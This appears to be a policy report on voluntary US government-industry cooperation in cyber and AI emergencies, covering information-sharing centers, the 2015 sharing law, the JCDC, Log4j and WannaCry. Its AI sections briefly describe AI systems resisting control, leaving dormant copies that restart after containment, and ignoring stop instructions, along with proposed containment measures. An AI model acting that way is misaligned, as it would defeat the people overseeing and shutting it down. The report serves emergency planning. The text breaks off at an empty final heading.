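# Voluntary Cooperation Between US Government and Industry in Infrastructure and AI Emergencies

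## What does voluntary coordination mean, and why does the US rely on it?

Voluntary coordination is joint action by government and private firms in which a firm may refuse without breaking the law. Under compulsion, by contrast, a statute, regulation, agency order or court order requires the firm to act. When hackers have attacked US pipelines, banks or telephone networks, the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary coordination. Officials warn companies, bring them together and ask for help, and the companies decide what to do with their own equipment. The most advanced artificial intelligence also runs on equipment that private companies own, so officials facing an AI emergency would start from much the same position.

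### Who owns the infrastructure

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's survey *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the executive branch's 16 infrastructure sectors, which include energy, water, financial services, communications and information technology. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates work across them. AI has no sector of its own, but the advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the government to designate it as critical infrastructure, arguing that no single company can defend against weaknesses shared by many firms' systems.

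Officials and journalists often say that the private sector owns 85 percent of US infrastructure. The earliest known official use of the figure is in the 2002 *National Strategy for Homeland Security*, which described the private sector as "owner of 85 percent of our infrastructure" without citing a source. Rosenzweig (2021), a former homeland security official, looked for the data behind the figure in *Is It Really 85 Percent?* He found that a 2011 report from the federal disaster agency cites a 2009 report from Congress's auditors, who had taken the number from the Department of Homeland Security. The disaster agency is part of that department, so the department was in effect citing itself. Two large official studies of the nation's infrastructure, from 1997 and January 2001, do not contain the figure. Rosenzweig concluded that it was probably a good-faith estimate with no survey or census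 behind it.

Three students at George Washington University later counted owners in water, food and non-nuclear energy, and found that the private share depends on what one counts. *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent* (Rosenzweig, 2022) reports that private owners hold 77 percent of utilities in Florida, but the 23 percent that are public serve 92 percent of the population. Dale Peterson, who writes on the security of industrial control systems, found in the same paper's water tables that public utilities serve 82 percent of Californians and 95 percent of Texans, but only 38 percent of people in Delaware. In energy, by contrast, CISA puts the private share at more than 80 percent, a figure that the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure* page repeats.

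So the exact national share is unknown, but it is large. AI is simpler because private companies own both the leading models and the data centers that run them.

### From a warning to an order

Government and firms can respond to an emergency in several ways, which differ mainly in how free the firm is to refuse. The table lists them from least to most binding.

| Instrument | What happens | Can the firm refuse? |
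|---|---|---|
| Sharing a warning | Officials or another firm pass on signs of an attack | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Convening firms | Officials bring companies together to compare findings and plan | Yes, by staying away |
| Request | An official asks a firm for a particular action | Yes |
| Request backed by a threat of regulation | The official asks, and holds or seeks the power to order | Yes in law, but refusal may bring a binding rule |
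| Court order sought by a firm | A firm asks a judge to let it block or seize an attacker's systems | The firm chooses whether to sue; whoever the order binds must obey |
| Agency order | An agency uses a power that Congress gave it | No, unless a court sets the order aside |

Cases in the middle of this range are the hardest to classify. For years, the Transportation Security Administration had legal authority over pipeline operators but chose to work out voluntary cybersecurity standards with the industry. It issued binding directives only after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. Until then, operators could reject the agency's advice without penalty, but they knew it could impose requirements instead. A court order sought by a company is also only partly voluntary, because the company chooses to go to court but the hosting company or domain registry must carry out the judge's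 order.

### Four kinds of emergency action

The action the government requests matters as much as how it makes the request. It may ask a firm to share what it has seen, fix its own systems, cut off another party, or shut down its own service, and each of these burdens different parties.

A company that reports a weakness takes on the risk of having admitted it, while much of the benefit goes to companies that the attackers have not reached yet. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council system that had let companies discuss cyber risks privately with officials. According to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the oil and natural gas sector then stopped giving the federal government its cyber working group's findings until the department could restore legal protections.

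CISA can require an internet provider to identify the customer behind a vulnerable piece of infrastructure equipment, and then warns the owner. The owner pays for the repair and gets most of the benefit of a safer system, so firms should need the least persuading to take this action, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the up-front costs can be significant.

When a company cuts off a third party, the target bears most of the loss. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observed that cloud and telecommunications companies routinely work with the Justice Department to disrupt botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The companies spend engineers' and lawyers' time on this work, while the criminals lose their network. Innocent customers who share a server with the criminals may also lose service.

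A shutdown hurts the firm and everyone who depends on it. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan threatened the whole distribution system. The governor pleaded with residents in an emergency alert to turn down their thermostats, and automakers had to halt production temporarily, even though the fire was at another company's site. When Colonial Pipeline shut its fuel line in 2021, the shutdown also hurt drivers along the East Coast.

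Voluntary coordination is hardest when acting would cost a firm more than it expects to lose by not acting. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $50 million, while continuing to operate would expose it to an expected loss of $10 million and everyone else to an expected loss of $500 million. The public would want the shutdown, but a company that considered only its own finances would refuse. There is some evidence that companies reason this way. A 2011 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that a company's own cost-benefit analysis was the most important factor in its spending on reducing risk. Many owners also thought that the government would, or should, cover the wider social costs of a terrorist attack on their facilities. But the study concerned investment made in calm times. During a crisis, with customers and reporters watching, a company may give more weight to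 its reputation.

### Why the US came to rely on cooperation

The first reason the US relies on voluntary coordination is ownership. The owner of a pipeline or a data center has staff on site who can operate it or shut it down, and federal policy since the 1990s has left owners with the final responsibility for managing risk to their own assets.

The Heritage Foundation's *Securing America's Critical Infrastructures* concluded from the 85 percent figure that much of the expertise needed for protection also lies outside the federal government. That conclusion is more reliable than the figure itself. The engineers who understand a particular control system mostly work for the company that runs it, and an official who ordered a shutdown without their advice could easily make matters worse.

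The law also limits what officials can demand. Even in an emergency, an American agency can order a company to act only if the Constitution or Congress gives it that power. The Supreme Court made this clear in 1952, when it blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it gave the department wide responsibilities but fairly narrow powers to regulate. Some of those powers have since lapsed. In 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the department's anti-terrorism rules for chemical plants, but the bill stalled in the Senate and the program expired. Its inspectors could then only offer help, which plants could decline. China's government has more direct control over its carriers and cloud firms.

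Within those limits, presidents favored voluntary cooperation over regulation. In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), the founding document of this policy, President Clinton made market incentives "the first choice" and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market". He preferred that owners take part voluntarily but kept the government's full legal powers available. Industry also preferred the voluntary approach. In 2012, a bill to set cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure failed in the Senate after the US Chamber of Commerce campaigned against it.

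The federal government has since become less confident in voluntary coordination. The Biden administration said that its cybersecurity strategy "recognizes the limits of a voluntary approach", as MeriTalk's *White House Enlists Intel Agencies in Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported. Congress had already passed a law in 2022 that requires infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes as a substantive change from leaving disclosure to the companies. CISA proposed a detailed rule to implement the law in April 2024 and was still holding town halls with industry in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) noted in September 2026 that the final rule had not been published.

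It is hard to tell whether cooperation works well enough to justify the preference for it, and the Congressional Research Service found few rigorous studies. One of them, from 2013, concluded that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong groups of actively participating companies. Companies can also lose trust in the government. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, reported that JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy had joined a new alliance to plan for a major crisis, at a time when some operators doubted that the government was willing or able to help them. Even so, the White House has extended the voluntary model to AI. In a 2026 executive order, it directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity through voluntary collaboration, according to the law firm K&L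 Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

### What an AI emergency would ask of a company

An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system is causing or about to cause serious harm, and people must stop it or cut it off within hours or days. The system might be acting on its own or for a criminal who is using it. The term is broader than "loss of control", which much of the research addresses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a definition of loss of control in which regaining control is already "extremely costly or impossible". An AI emergency also includes cases where the developer could stop the system with one command and has to decide whether to do so.

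Frontier AI developers and cloud providers would matter most. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing power in their data centers.

The developer might have to take any of the four kinds of action: warn victims and officials, repair a faulty safeguard, close the account of a customer who is misusing the model, or withdraw the model from everyone. Withdrawal would stop the work of every business that had built the model into its products and send some of them to a competitor. It would also fail if someone had already copied the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, onto machines the developer does not control.

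At that point the task passes to whoever runs the machines. A cloud provider would have to work out which of its computers were running the system, isolate them from the network, suspend the account and preserve the evidence. As in a botnet takedown, the provider would be cutting off a third party. Providers are glad to lose a botnet operator, who is a criminal, but the account in an AI emergency could belong to a frontier developer that is among the provider's largest customers.

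Gruetzemacher's framework suggests how far the requests could go. For a system actively resisting control, he proposes first monitoring it more closely and isolating particular machines, then shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, and in the worst case turning off electricity and accepting catastrophic damage to everyone else. He also warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies that restart once the measures are relaxed. A provider might therefore have to keep machines offline well after the visible harm had stopped. For accidents, he favors automatic cutoffs agreed beforehand, like trading halts on a stock exchange, so that a company would not have to decide during the crisis. These are only proposals, and he does not address how anyone would detect such an incident and confirm that it was real.

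The government would need the companies' help even to understand what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, a research organization, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. They faced a huge cyberattack that turned out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controlled. Many players pointed out that the people able to analyze such a system work mainly in the private sector, and that the government would depend on network owners for information about what it was doing. They wanted a plan to find the compromised systems and shut them down, and said that the country had not done the thinking needed to write one. The exercise shows what experienced people believe is missing, but it cannot rule out the existence of a plan they had never seen.

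There is also no agreement on when to start an emergency response. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger one. Reporting laws would not solve this problem. The 2022 law gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026), and an AI emergency could be over by then. California, New York and the European Union now require reports of AI incidents, but The Future Society, a policy group, points out that no federal plan governs what should happen after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

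No one has yet had to manage an AI emergency on the scale of the RAND exercise, so most of the evidence about how companies would behave comes from smaller incidents and other industries. Four questions make such different events comparable: whether the firm or an official decided on the action, who bore the cost, who could have refused (including hosting companies and customers as well as the firm at the center), and how long it took from the first sign of trouble until the harm stopped.

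## How do firms and the government share warnings?

Passing on a warning usually costs a firm less than repairing or shutting down a system. The United States has permanent arrangements for sharing warnings, mainly Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which are member organizations through which firms in one sector exchange warnings about threats. A 2015 law protects firms that share in this way but does not require anyone to send or act on a warning.

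### The sector centers

The centers began with President Clinton's 1998 directive on infrastructure protection. The administration told its officials to encourage the creation of an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would collect companies' reports and pass its analysis to both industry and a new FBI warning center. NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications, described the center as a private body that would also remove details from the reports that companies would not want others to see.

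Industry built separate centers for different sectors. Financial firms opened the first in 1999. In early 2000 the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, where telephone companies and government staff already worked together, became the center for that industry. Organizations that own or operate something in a sector can generally join its center, but the centers vet applicants to keep criminals from seeing the warnings.

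The centers are funded differently. Banks and insurers pay the financial center dues that rise with the firm's size. The electricity center belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards. The corporation covers the center's cost through charges on electricity users, so utilities can join without paying a fee. A utility might hesitate to admit a weakness to an organization that can penalize it, so the corporation keeps the center's staff apart from its enforcement staff.

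The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs the center that serves states, cities, tribes and school districts. The center relied on federal money for years, and basic membership was free. CISA cut about $10 million of the center's funding in March 2025 and let the remaining agreement end on September 30, 2025. The nonprofit then began charging for membership. Small towns and school districts, which have some of the smallest security budgets, now have to pay for warnings that the federal government used to fund.

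A typical warning might begin when a bank finds in its server logs that a computer at one internet address is testing whether the bank has installed a recent security patch. An analyst at the bank removes any customer details and sends the address to the financial center, with a color code for how widely recipients may share it. The center's staff compare the report with those from other members, then alert the membership, leaving out the bank's name if the bank prefers. Security teams at other banks can then block the address themselves or let their equipment block it automatically.

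The center can also forward the report to CISA, which runs a system called Automated Indicator Sharing. To take part, an organization signs an agreement and connects its own server to the government's. Reports use a standard format that security equipment can read directly. CISA checks and cleans each report, then sends it to every participant, withholding the sender's name unless the sender agrees to reveal it. Most of the reports come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some describe threats that agencies discovered through classified programs, though the findings themselves are not secret.

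### One warning, step by step

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how these ways of sharing warnings work together. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, and it spread between Windows computers. It first appeared in Europe at 3:24 a.m. US Eastern time on Friday, May 12, according to WEIS Radio's *A timeline of the WannaCry cyberattack*, which cites the *Financial Times* for the time. Hospitals in England were reporting problems by late morning.

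In the United States, engineers from member companies of Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing center, shared what they knew about how the malware worked and spread. They confirmed four controls that would keep an infection from disrupting a business. Health-ISAC's *Sharing Info in Times of Industry Crisis* describes how the center sent the four controls to all its members, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Homeland Security. The advice eventually reached the rest of the health sector.

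On Saturday, May 13, HHS held a conference call for the sector with more than 1,800 participants. In its written summary, HHS (2017) also warned that someone had telephoned a hospital, claimed to work for Microsoft, and offered help in exchange for access to the hospital's servers. A partner organization had noticed the trick, and HHS told everyone to expect similar attempts. Later calls drew up to 3,100 participants each, and the department sent daily answers to common questions, according to testimony in Health Data Management's *HHS center for cyber threat sharing helped lead response to malware attack*. Officials told Congress that HHS had never organized itself this way for a cyberattack.

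About a day passed between the first sighting in Europe and a national call. It is much harder to say how many infections the warnings prevented, because within 24 hours a British researcher had found a "kill switch" that slowed the attack worldwide, which helped hospitals whether or not they had been warned. Healthcare IT News' *Wannacry timeline* notes that Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months earlier, but not everyone had installed it. Many victims therefore had both a warning and a patch available but were not required to act on either.

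WannaCry was also an easy case for cooperation. The attacker was an outsider, every hospital was at risk at once, and engineers could explain how to stop the program without admitting a fault in their employer's product. An AI developer whose model was causing the harm would have much more to lose by speaking up.

### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to reassure companies whose lawyers worried about the consequences of sharing information. The law has the same initials as the agency CISA, which Congress created separately three years later.

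The 2015 sharing law covers two kinds of information. One kind, a "cyber threat indicator," is information needed to describe or identify a threat or a weakness. It can be a pattern of suspicious scanning, a security flaw, a method of exploiting one, a trick that gets legitimate users to let an attacker in, the address of a server that controls infected machines, or a description of the harm done. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, gives everyday examples. A software publisher may report a flaw in its own product, and an engineering company may describe the types of files an intruder stole, so that similar companies can protect theirs.

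A "defensive measure" is a device, technique or other step that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Congress excluded anything that destroys, substantially harms or breaks into someone else's system without the owner's consent, so a company that hacks back at its attacker gets no protection for doing so.

A firm gets several protections, each with limits, if it shares information for a cybersecurity purpose and guards it against unauthorized access. The firm must also remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

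| Protection | What the firm gains | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a private firm for sharing with another firm, an information-sharing center or CISA's reporting channels | A report sent only to the FBI generally does not qualify, and customers can still sue over the breach itself |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators, defensive measures and help with an attack | Price fixing and other collusion remain illegal |
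| Public records | Federal, state and local agencies cannot release the information under open-records laws | It covers indicators and defensive measures, not everything a firm tells officials |
| Regulatory use | Regulators cannot use the information to take action against a firm's lawful activities | Agencies with cybersecurity powers may draw on it when they write new rules |
| Privilege and trade secrets | Sharing with the federal government does not give up legal privilege or trade-secret protection | The information must have had that protection already |

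The antitrust exemption mostly gave companies certainty, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The protections depend on who is sharing. A city's water utility counts as a private entity and gets all of them, as DHS and the Justice Department explain, but other parts of the city government do not get the liability or antitrust protection.

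Congress meant the arrangement to be voluntary. The 2015 sharing law creates no duty to share a warning or act on one. It also forbids federal agencies to withhold warnings from a company just because it has not shared any itself. Mandatory reporting of serious incidents comes from a separate 2022 law.

The law does not specifically address AI, so how it applies is uncertain. If a model broke into another company's network, the model's developer could probably share the addresses it had used and the flaws it had exploited, since both describe an attack on a computer system. The law would probably not protect a developer that told its competitors it had discovered that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because that discovery involves no threat to an information system.

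Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share intelligence about attacks. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the law's existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone collects large numbers of a model's answers and uses them to train a copy. There may be a real gap here, because the law excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use, and some distillation might do no more than that.

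### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress gave the law a ten-year term, and it expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. A funding bill revived it on November 12, 2025. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* noted that Congress changed only the end date, to January 30, 2026. The revival also settled doubts about companies' participation in information-sharing centers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025).

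The law then lapsed a second time. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reports that on February 3, 2026, four days after the January deadline, President Trump signed a renewal that ran through September 30. Public Law 119-103, approved on September 2, moved the expiry to December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Congress had not renewed the law beyond that date when Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) appeared on November 23.

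The delay does not reflect broad opposition. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups had asked Congress to renew the law for another ten years. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have little time to warn each other. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials also want a straightforward extension, and the House put a ten-year renewal into its version of the annual defense bill.

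The Senate's version has no such provision. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has blocked any long renewal unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the agency's past work on disinformation. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law.

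No one appears to have published figures on how much sharing fell during the lapses. The best evidence is the impression of Daniel, who told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. His alliance's members already shared regularly, so he would more easily notice if they stopped than if other organizations never started.

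In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service warned that without the law's explicit permissions, private exchange of threat information and the market for outside security services might collapse. Neither seems to have collapsed during the law's two lapses, but these were a weak test. One lasted six weeks and the other four days, and companies had good reason to expect that Congress would restore the law. During the first lapse, Peters introduced a bill that would have made the protections retroactive.

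Losing legal protection can still lead an industry to stop sharing information. The oil and gas sector stopped sharing its findings after the council system ended and companies' lawyers lost confidence that they were protected. The council protections were separate from those in the 2015 sharing law.

### What auditors found

Auditors have found bigger problems with the government's own sharing than the lapses seem to have caused. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2022 that many of the indicators in CISA's automated system lacked the background recipients needed to act on them. A hospital cannot tell from an internet address alone who is using it, what they want, or whether blocking it would also cut off a legitimate service.

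In September 2024 the inspector general found that the system had also shrunk. Between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell by more than half, and the number of indicators by more than 90 percent. Much of the drop occurred because a single federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. CISA had also done too little to recruit and keep organizations.

These figures show how much the system depended on a few suppliers, but they do not measure how well Americans shared warnings overall. Companies may have moved to their sector's center, a commercial service or a private chat group, none of which the inspector general counted. Volume is also a poor guide to usefulness, because one well-explained warning can be more useful than a million addresses that attackers have abandoned.

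The results on privacy, a central worry in Congress in 2015, have been better. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews did not find that anyone had shared personal information in violation of the law.

Government warnings have also become scarcer because of cuts in staff and money, according to Daniel. He said that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains the national catalog of software flaws, now adds explanatory detail to only some entries. Renewing the 2015 sharing law would not fix either problem, although Bureaucracy Times reported that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked for a long-term renewal.

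### Why a firm may take warnings and give none

Even a firm with perfect legal protection may prefer to receive warnings without sharing its own. Imagine a center with 100 member banks, each of which spots one new attack a year. Reporting the attack costs a bank $20,000 in staff and lawyers' time and saves each of the other 99 banks $5,000. If all of them report, each bank spends $20,000 and receives warnings worth $495,000. A bank that stays silent while the others report receives the same warnings and saves $20,000. But if every bank stays silent for that reason, none of them receives any warnings.

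Economists call this a free-rider problem. Reporting an attack takes staff time, and a company may also worry that customers will hear about it or that a competitor will use the news. CISA's automated system had a free-rider problem early on. Nextgov reported in June 2018 that only six organizations outside the federal government were sending indicators to it, while far more were receiving them.

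The centers try to make reporting safer and easier. They remove names, restrict who may see a report and do much of the analysis themselves, so a member can send in a rough observation rather than a polished warning. They also bring the same people together repeatedly. Members can see who never contributes, and a security manager who has taken help from a counterpart at another bank will find it awkward to withhold information the next time.

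Sharing can also help the company that shares. Engineers who studied WannaCry together checked their understanding of the program with specialists from other companies, which Health-ISAC lists as one of the benefits they received. Sharing works best during a live attack, when each company has only part of the information and expects to learn something from the others.

A private group can require its members to contribute intelligence. The Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members are mostly security companies, requires each member to supply a minimum amount to keep receiving everyone else's. Federal agencies cannot do the same, because the 2015 sharing law forbids them to make their warnings conditional on a company's own sharing. This restriction keeps the program voluntary, but it also removes the simplest remedy for free riding. Sector centers have a different reason to avoid a strict rule.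 Their small members often have no security staff and would have little to report, and expelling them would cut off warnings to the organizations that need them most.

The White House's AI task force has been discussing how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes. Legal protection might persuade victims to come forward, but frontier AI developers are harder to keep anonymous because there are so few of them. When a center removes a bank's name from a report, the bank could be any of thousands. If a center announced that an unnamed developer had lost control of one of its most capable models, competitors and reporters would have only a handful of companies to suspect.

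## What does the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative do, and who does its work for AI?

Some attacks call for several companies to act together because each one sees or controls only part of the problem. CISA organizes this work through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its program for planning for and responding to cyber threats with companies and other governments. The JCDC lost most of its contract staff in July 2025. The White House has since given much of the equivalent work for AI to newer groups.

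### A planning office with no power to order

The JCDC's legal basis is Section 1715 of the defense authorization act for 2021, which created a joint cyber planning office inside CISA. The office was to write plans for how government and industry would act together against attacks on critical infrastructure. The idea came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of legislators, officials and outside experts that wanted the two sides to plan together before a crisis. The act required CISA to consult companies but gave it no power to make them join or carry out a plan.

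Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative under its present name in August 2021. The first nine companies were Amazon Web Services, AT&T, CrowdStrike, FireEye Mandiant, Google Cloud, Lumen, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon. The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command also took part. In 2022 CISA added companies that make or defend industrial equipment, such as Siemens, Honeywell and Dragos. The founding companies can observe attacks on millions of customers, and three of them rent out the kind of data centers that run advanced AI.

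During an incident, members post what they see in shared online channels. A telephone company may notice unusual traffic, while a security firm has a copy of the malicious program and a cloud provider can see which account is controlling it. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), CISA staff then combine and check the reports, remove identifying details, and add what they know from other sources. They may then notify victims, publish the attacker's methods, or work out with members how to deal with the servers the attacker is using. Each company decides what action to take on its own network.

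Members also help CISA warn ransomware victims before criminals lock their files. The criminals often spend hours or days inside a network first, and a security company sometimes notices them during that time. The company tells CISA, whose regional staff then call the victim. CISA counted more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023, though that number alone does not show how many victims removed the intruders in time.

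The JCDC also writes plans in advance. In 2023 it published one for remote-management software. Technology contractors use this software to run their clients' computers, and criminals can use it to reach all of those clients at once.

### The Log4j response

The JCDC's first big test, a flaw in Log4j, came four months after its launch. Log4j is free software that Java programs use to record activity, such as the text a visitor types into a login page. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported that an attacker could enter a specially written line of text that, when Log4j recorded it, would make the computer download and run the attacker's program. The volunteers who maintain Log4j were still preparing a fix when the flaw became public on December 9. Attacks spread within hours, and CISA estimated that hundreds of millions of devices were vulnerable.

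Finding Log4j was harder than fixing it. Developers had built it into thousands of products, often inside other components, so a hospital or water utility might not know which of its machines contained Log4j until it heard from each supplier.

By December 11, Easterly had formed a group of senior leaders from JCDC companies to coordinate the response with the FBI and NSA. Members used a shared Slack channel to compare the attacks they were seeing. CISA briefed infrastructure operators by phone on December 13 and published a list of affected products that software makers and researchers could add to. On December 22, it issued joint advice with the FBI, the NSA, and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

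Much of this would have happened without the JCDC. Volunteers wrote the fix, security companies published their findings because customers wanted them, and the Dutch government's cyber center kept its own list of affected products. The JCDC probably added most by getting competitors to compare unfinished findings they would have hesitated to publish. CISA could then turn the results into one set of instructions, which mattered to small utilities with nobody on staff who could reconcile advice from a dozen vendors.

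The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, investigated the response to the Log4j flaw and reported in July 2022. It knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted. But the board found that nobody had authoritative figures on how often attackers used it, so it is impossible to say how much credit the JCDC deserves. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

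Officials used legal powers as well as cooperation. On December 17, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix their vulnerable systems or take them offline within six days. It could only recommend the same to private companies. In January 2022, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned companies that it might take legal action against any that left consumers exposed to the flaw.

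For most companies, responding to Log4j meant repairing their own systems. The work took a lot of labor (one federal department put 33,000 staff hours into it), but each owner got a safer network in return. The JCDC did not have to ask a member to withdraw a profitable product to protect other people, as an AI emergency might require.

### Complaints, then cuts

Some participants had doubts about the JCDC even before it lost staff. Politico reported in early 2024 that some outside security researchers had stopped contributing or cut back, partly because they thought CISA ran the program badly. That year, CISA's advisory committee urged the agency to define the program's purpose and membership more clearly. Growth may have been part of the problem, because a company willing to share rough findings with eight firms it knows may be more guarded with a much larger group.

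The program also depended heavily on contractors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's contract with the technology firm ICF expired on July 25, 2025, after the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew it in time. According to one person familiar with the matter, the JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10. CISA could keep those 10 only through emergency funding that it had to renew every two weeks. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, had required nearly all of the department's contracts to get her office's approval. Another person had heard that more than a thousand similar requests were waiting.

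The contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and helped CISA keep in touch with more than 100 other federal agencies. The JCDC's partnerships team had only a few federal employees to deal with them all. A CISA spokeswoman said the agency was eliminating waste and taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations, but CISA declined to identify those steps.

CISA as a whole also lost about a third of its workforce after the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. An industry source told Axios that companies now found it harder to know whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with. The remaining employees also seemed less free to work with industry. In an emergency, even a company that wants to help loses time if it doesn't know whom to call. Axios also noted that some experts had questioned how well CISA protected infrastructure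 before the cuts, so restoring its old staffing would not settle every complaint.

In 2026 the administration began to rebuild CISA, although its budget for the following year had proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs. Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor, described the agency in June as "about half-staffed" and promised to refill about 600 positions. By September, some 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Nick Andersen, the acting director, said his priorities included the cybersecurity and infrastructure security divisions and regional field staff. CISA was also setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

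CISA does not appear to have published a staffing figure for the JCDC, so it is unclear how far the program has recovered. In October the agency began a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the head of security at the software company Palantir, as director. CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). Some people in the industry questioned LoSapio's plans and wondered whether he would keep Andersen (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump’s latest CISA nominee*).

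### What the JCDC prepared for AI

The JCDC held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024, in which participants talked through an imaginary crisis and said what they would do at each stage. In June, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated attack on an AI system. In September, the company Scale AI hosted a larger exercise in San Francisco about an AI incident in the financial sector.

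CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the exercises' aims, which included learning how an AI incident might differ from an ordinary one, finding opportunities to share information, and working out how officials and companies should deal with each other. Such exercises can show who would call whom, but they are weaker evidence of what a company would give up in a real emergency, because it loses nothing by agreeing to shut down an imaginary product.

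CISA used the lessons to write the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which it released on January 14, 2025, six days before the change of administration. The playbook explains how AI developers, their suppliers and the businesses that use AI can share information with the JCDC. Its checklist for reporting an incident adds several items to the usual internet addresses and malicious files:

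- the name, version and developer of the model
- the prompt an attacker used and the model's response
- outside systems that the model may have been able to reach directly
- any repair, such as returning to an earlier version of the model

A list of the systems a model could reach would be especially useful in an AI emergency, because responders would know where to look for further damage. A developer whose own model had broken into another company could fill in most of the checklist. The items about the attacker would fit poorly, because they are about a malicious person or group and the developer would be reporting its own product.

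Two limits of the playbook matter more than its checklist. Every action under it is voluntary, including reporting. CISA also excluded risks to human life, health, property and the environment, and told organizations to handle them through their own procedures. If an AI system that schedules operations at several hospitals began canceling urgent surgery because an intruder had tampered with the model, the hospitals could use the playbook to share evidence of the tampering, but they would need a separate plan to protect patients. If no intruder was involved, the playbook might not apply at all.

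The playbook offers no legal protection beyond that of the 2015 information-sharing law, which might not cover a developer's private finding that its model sometimes ignores instructions to stop.

### The June order and the July group

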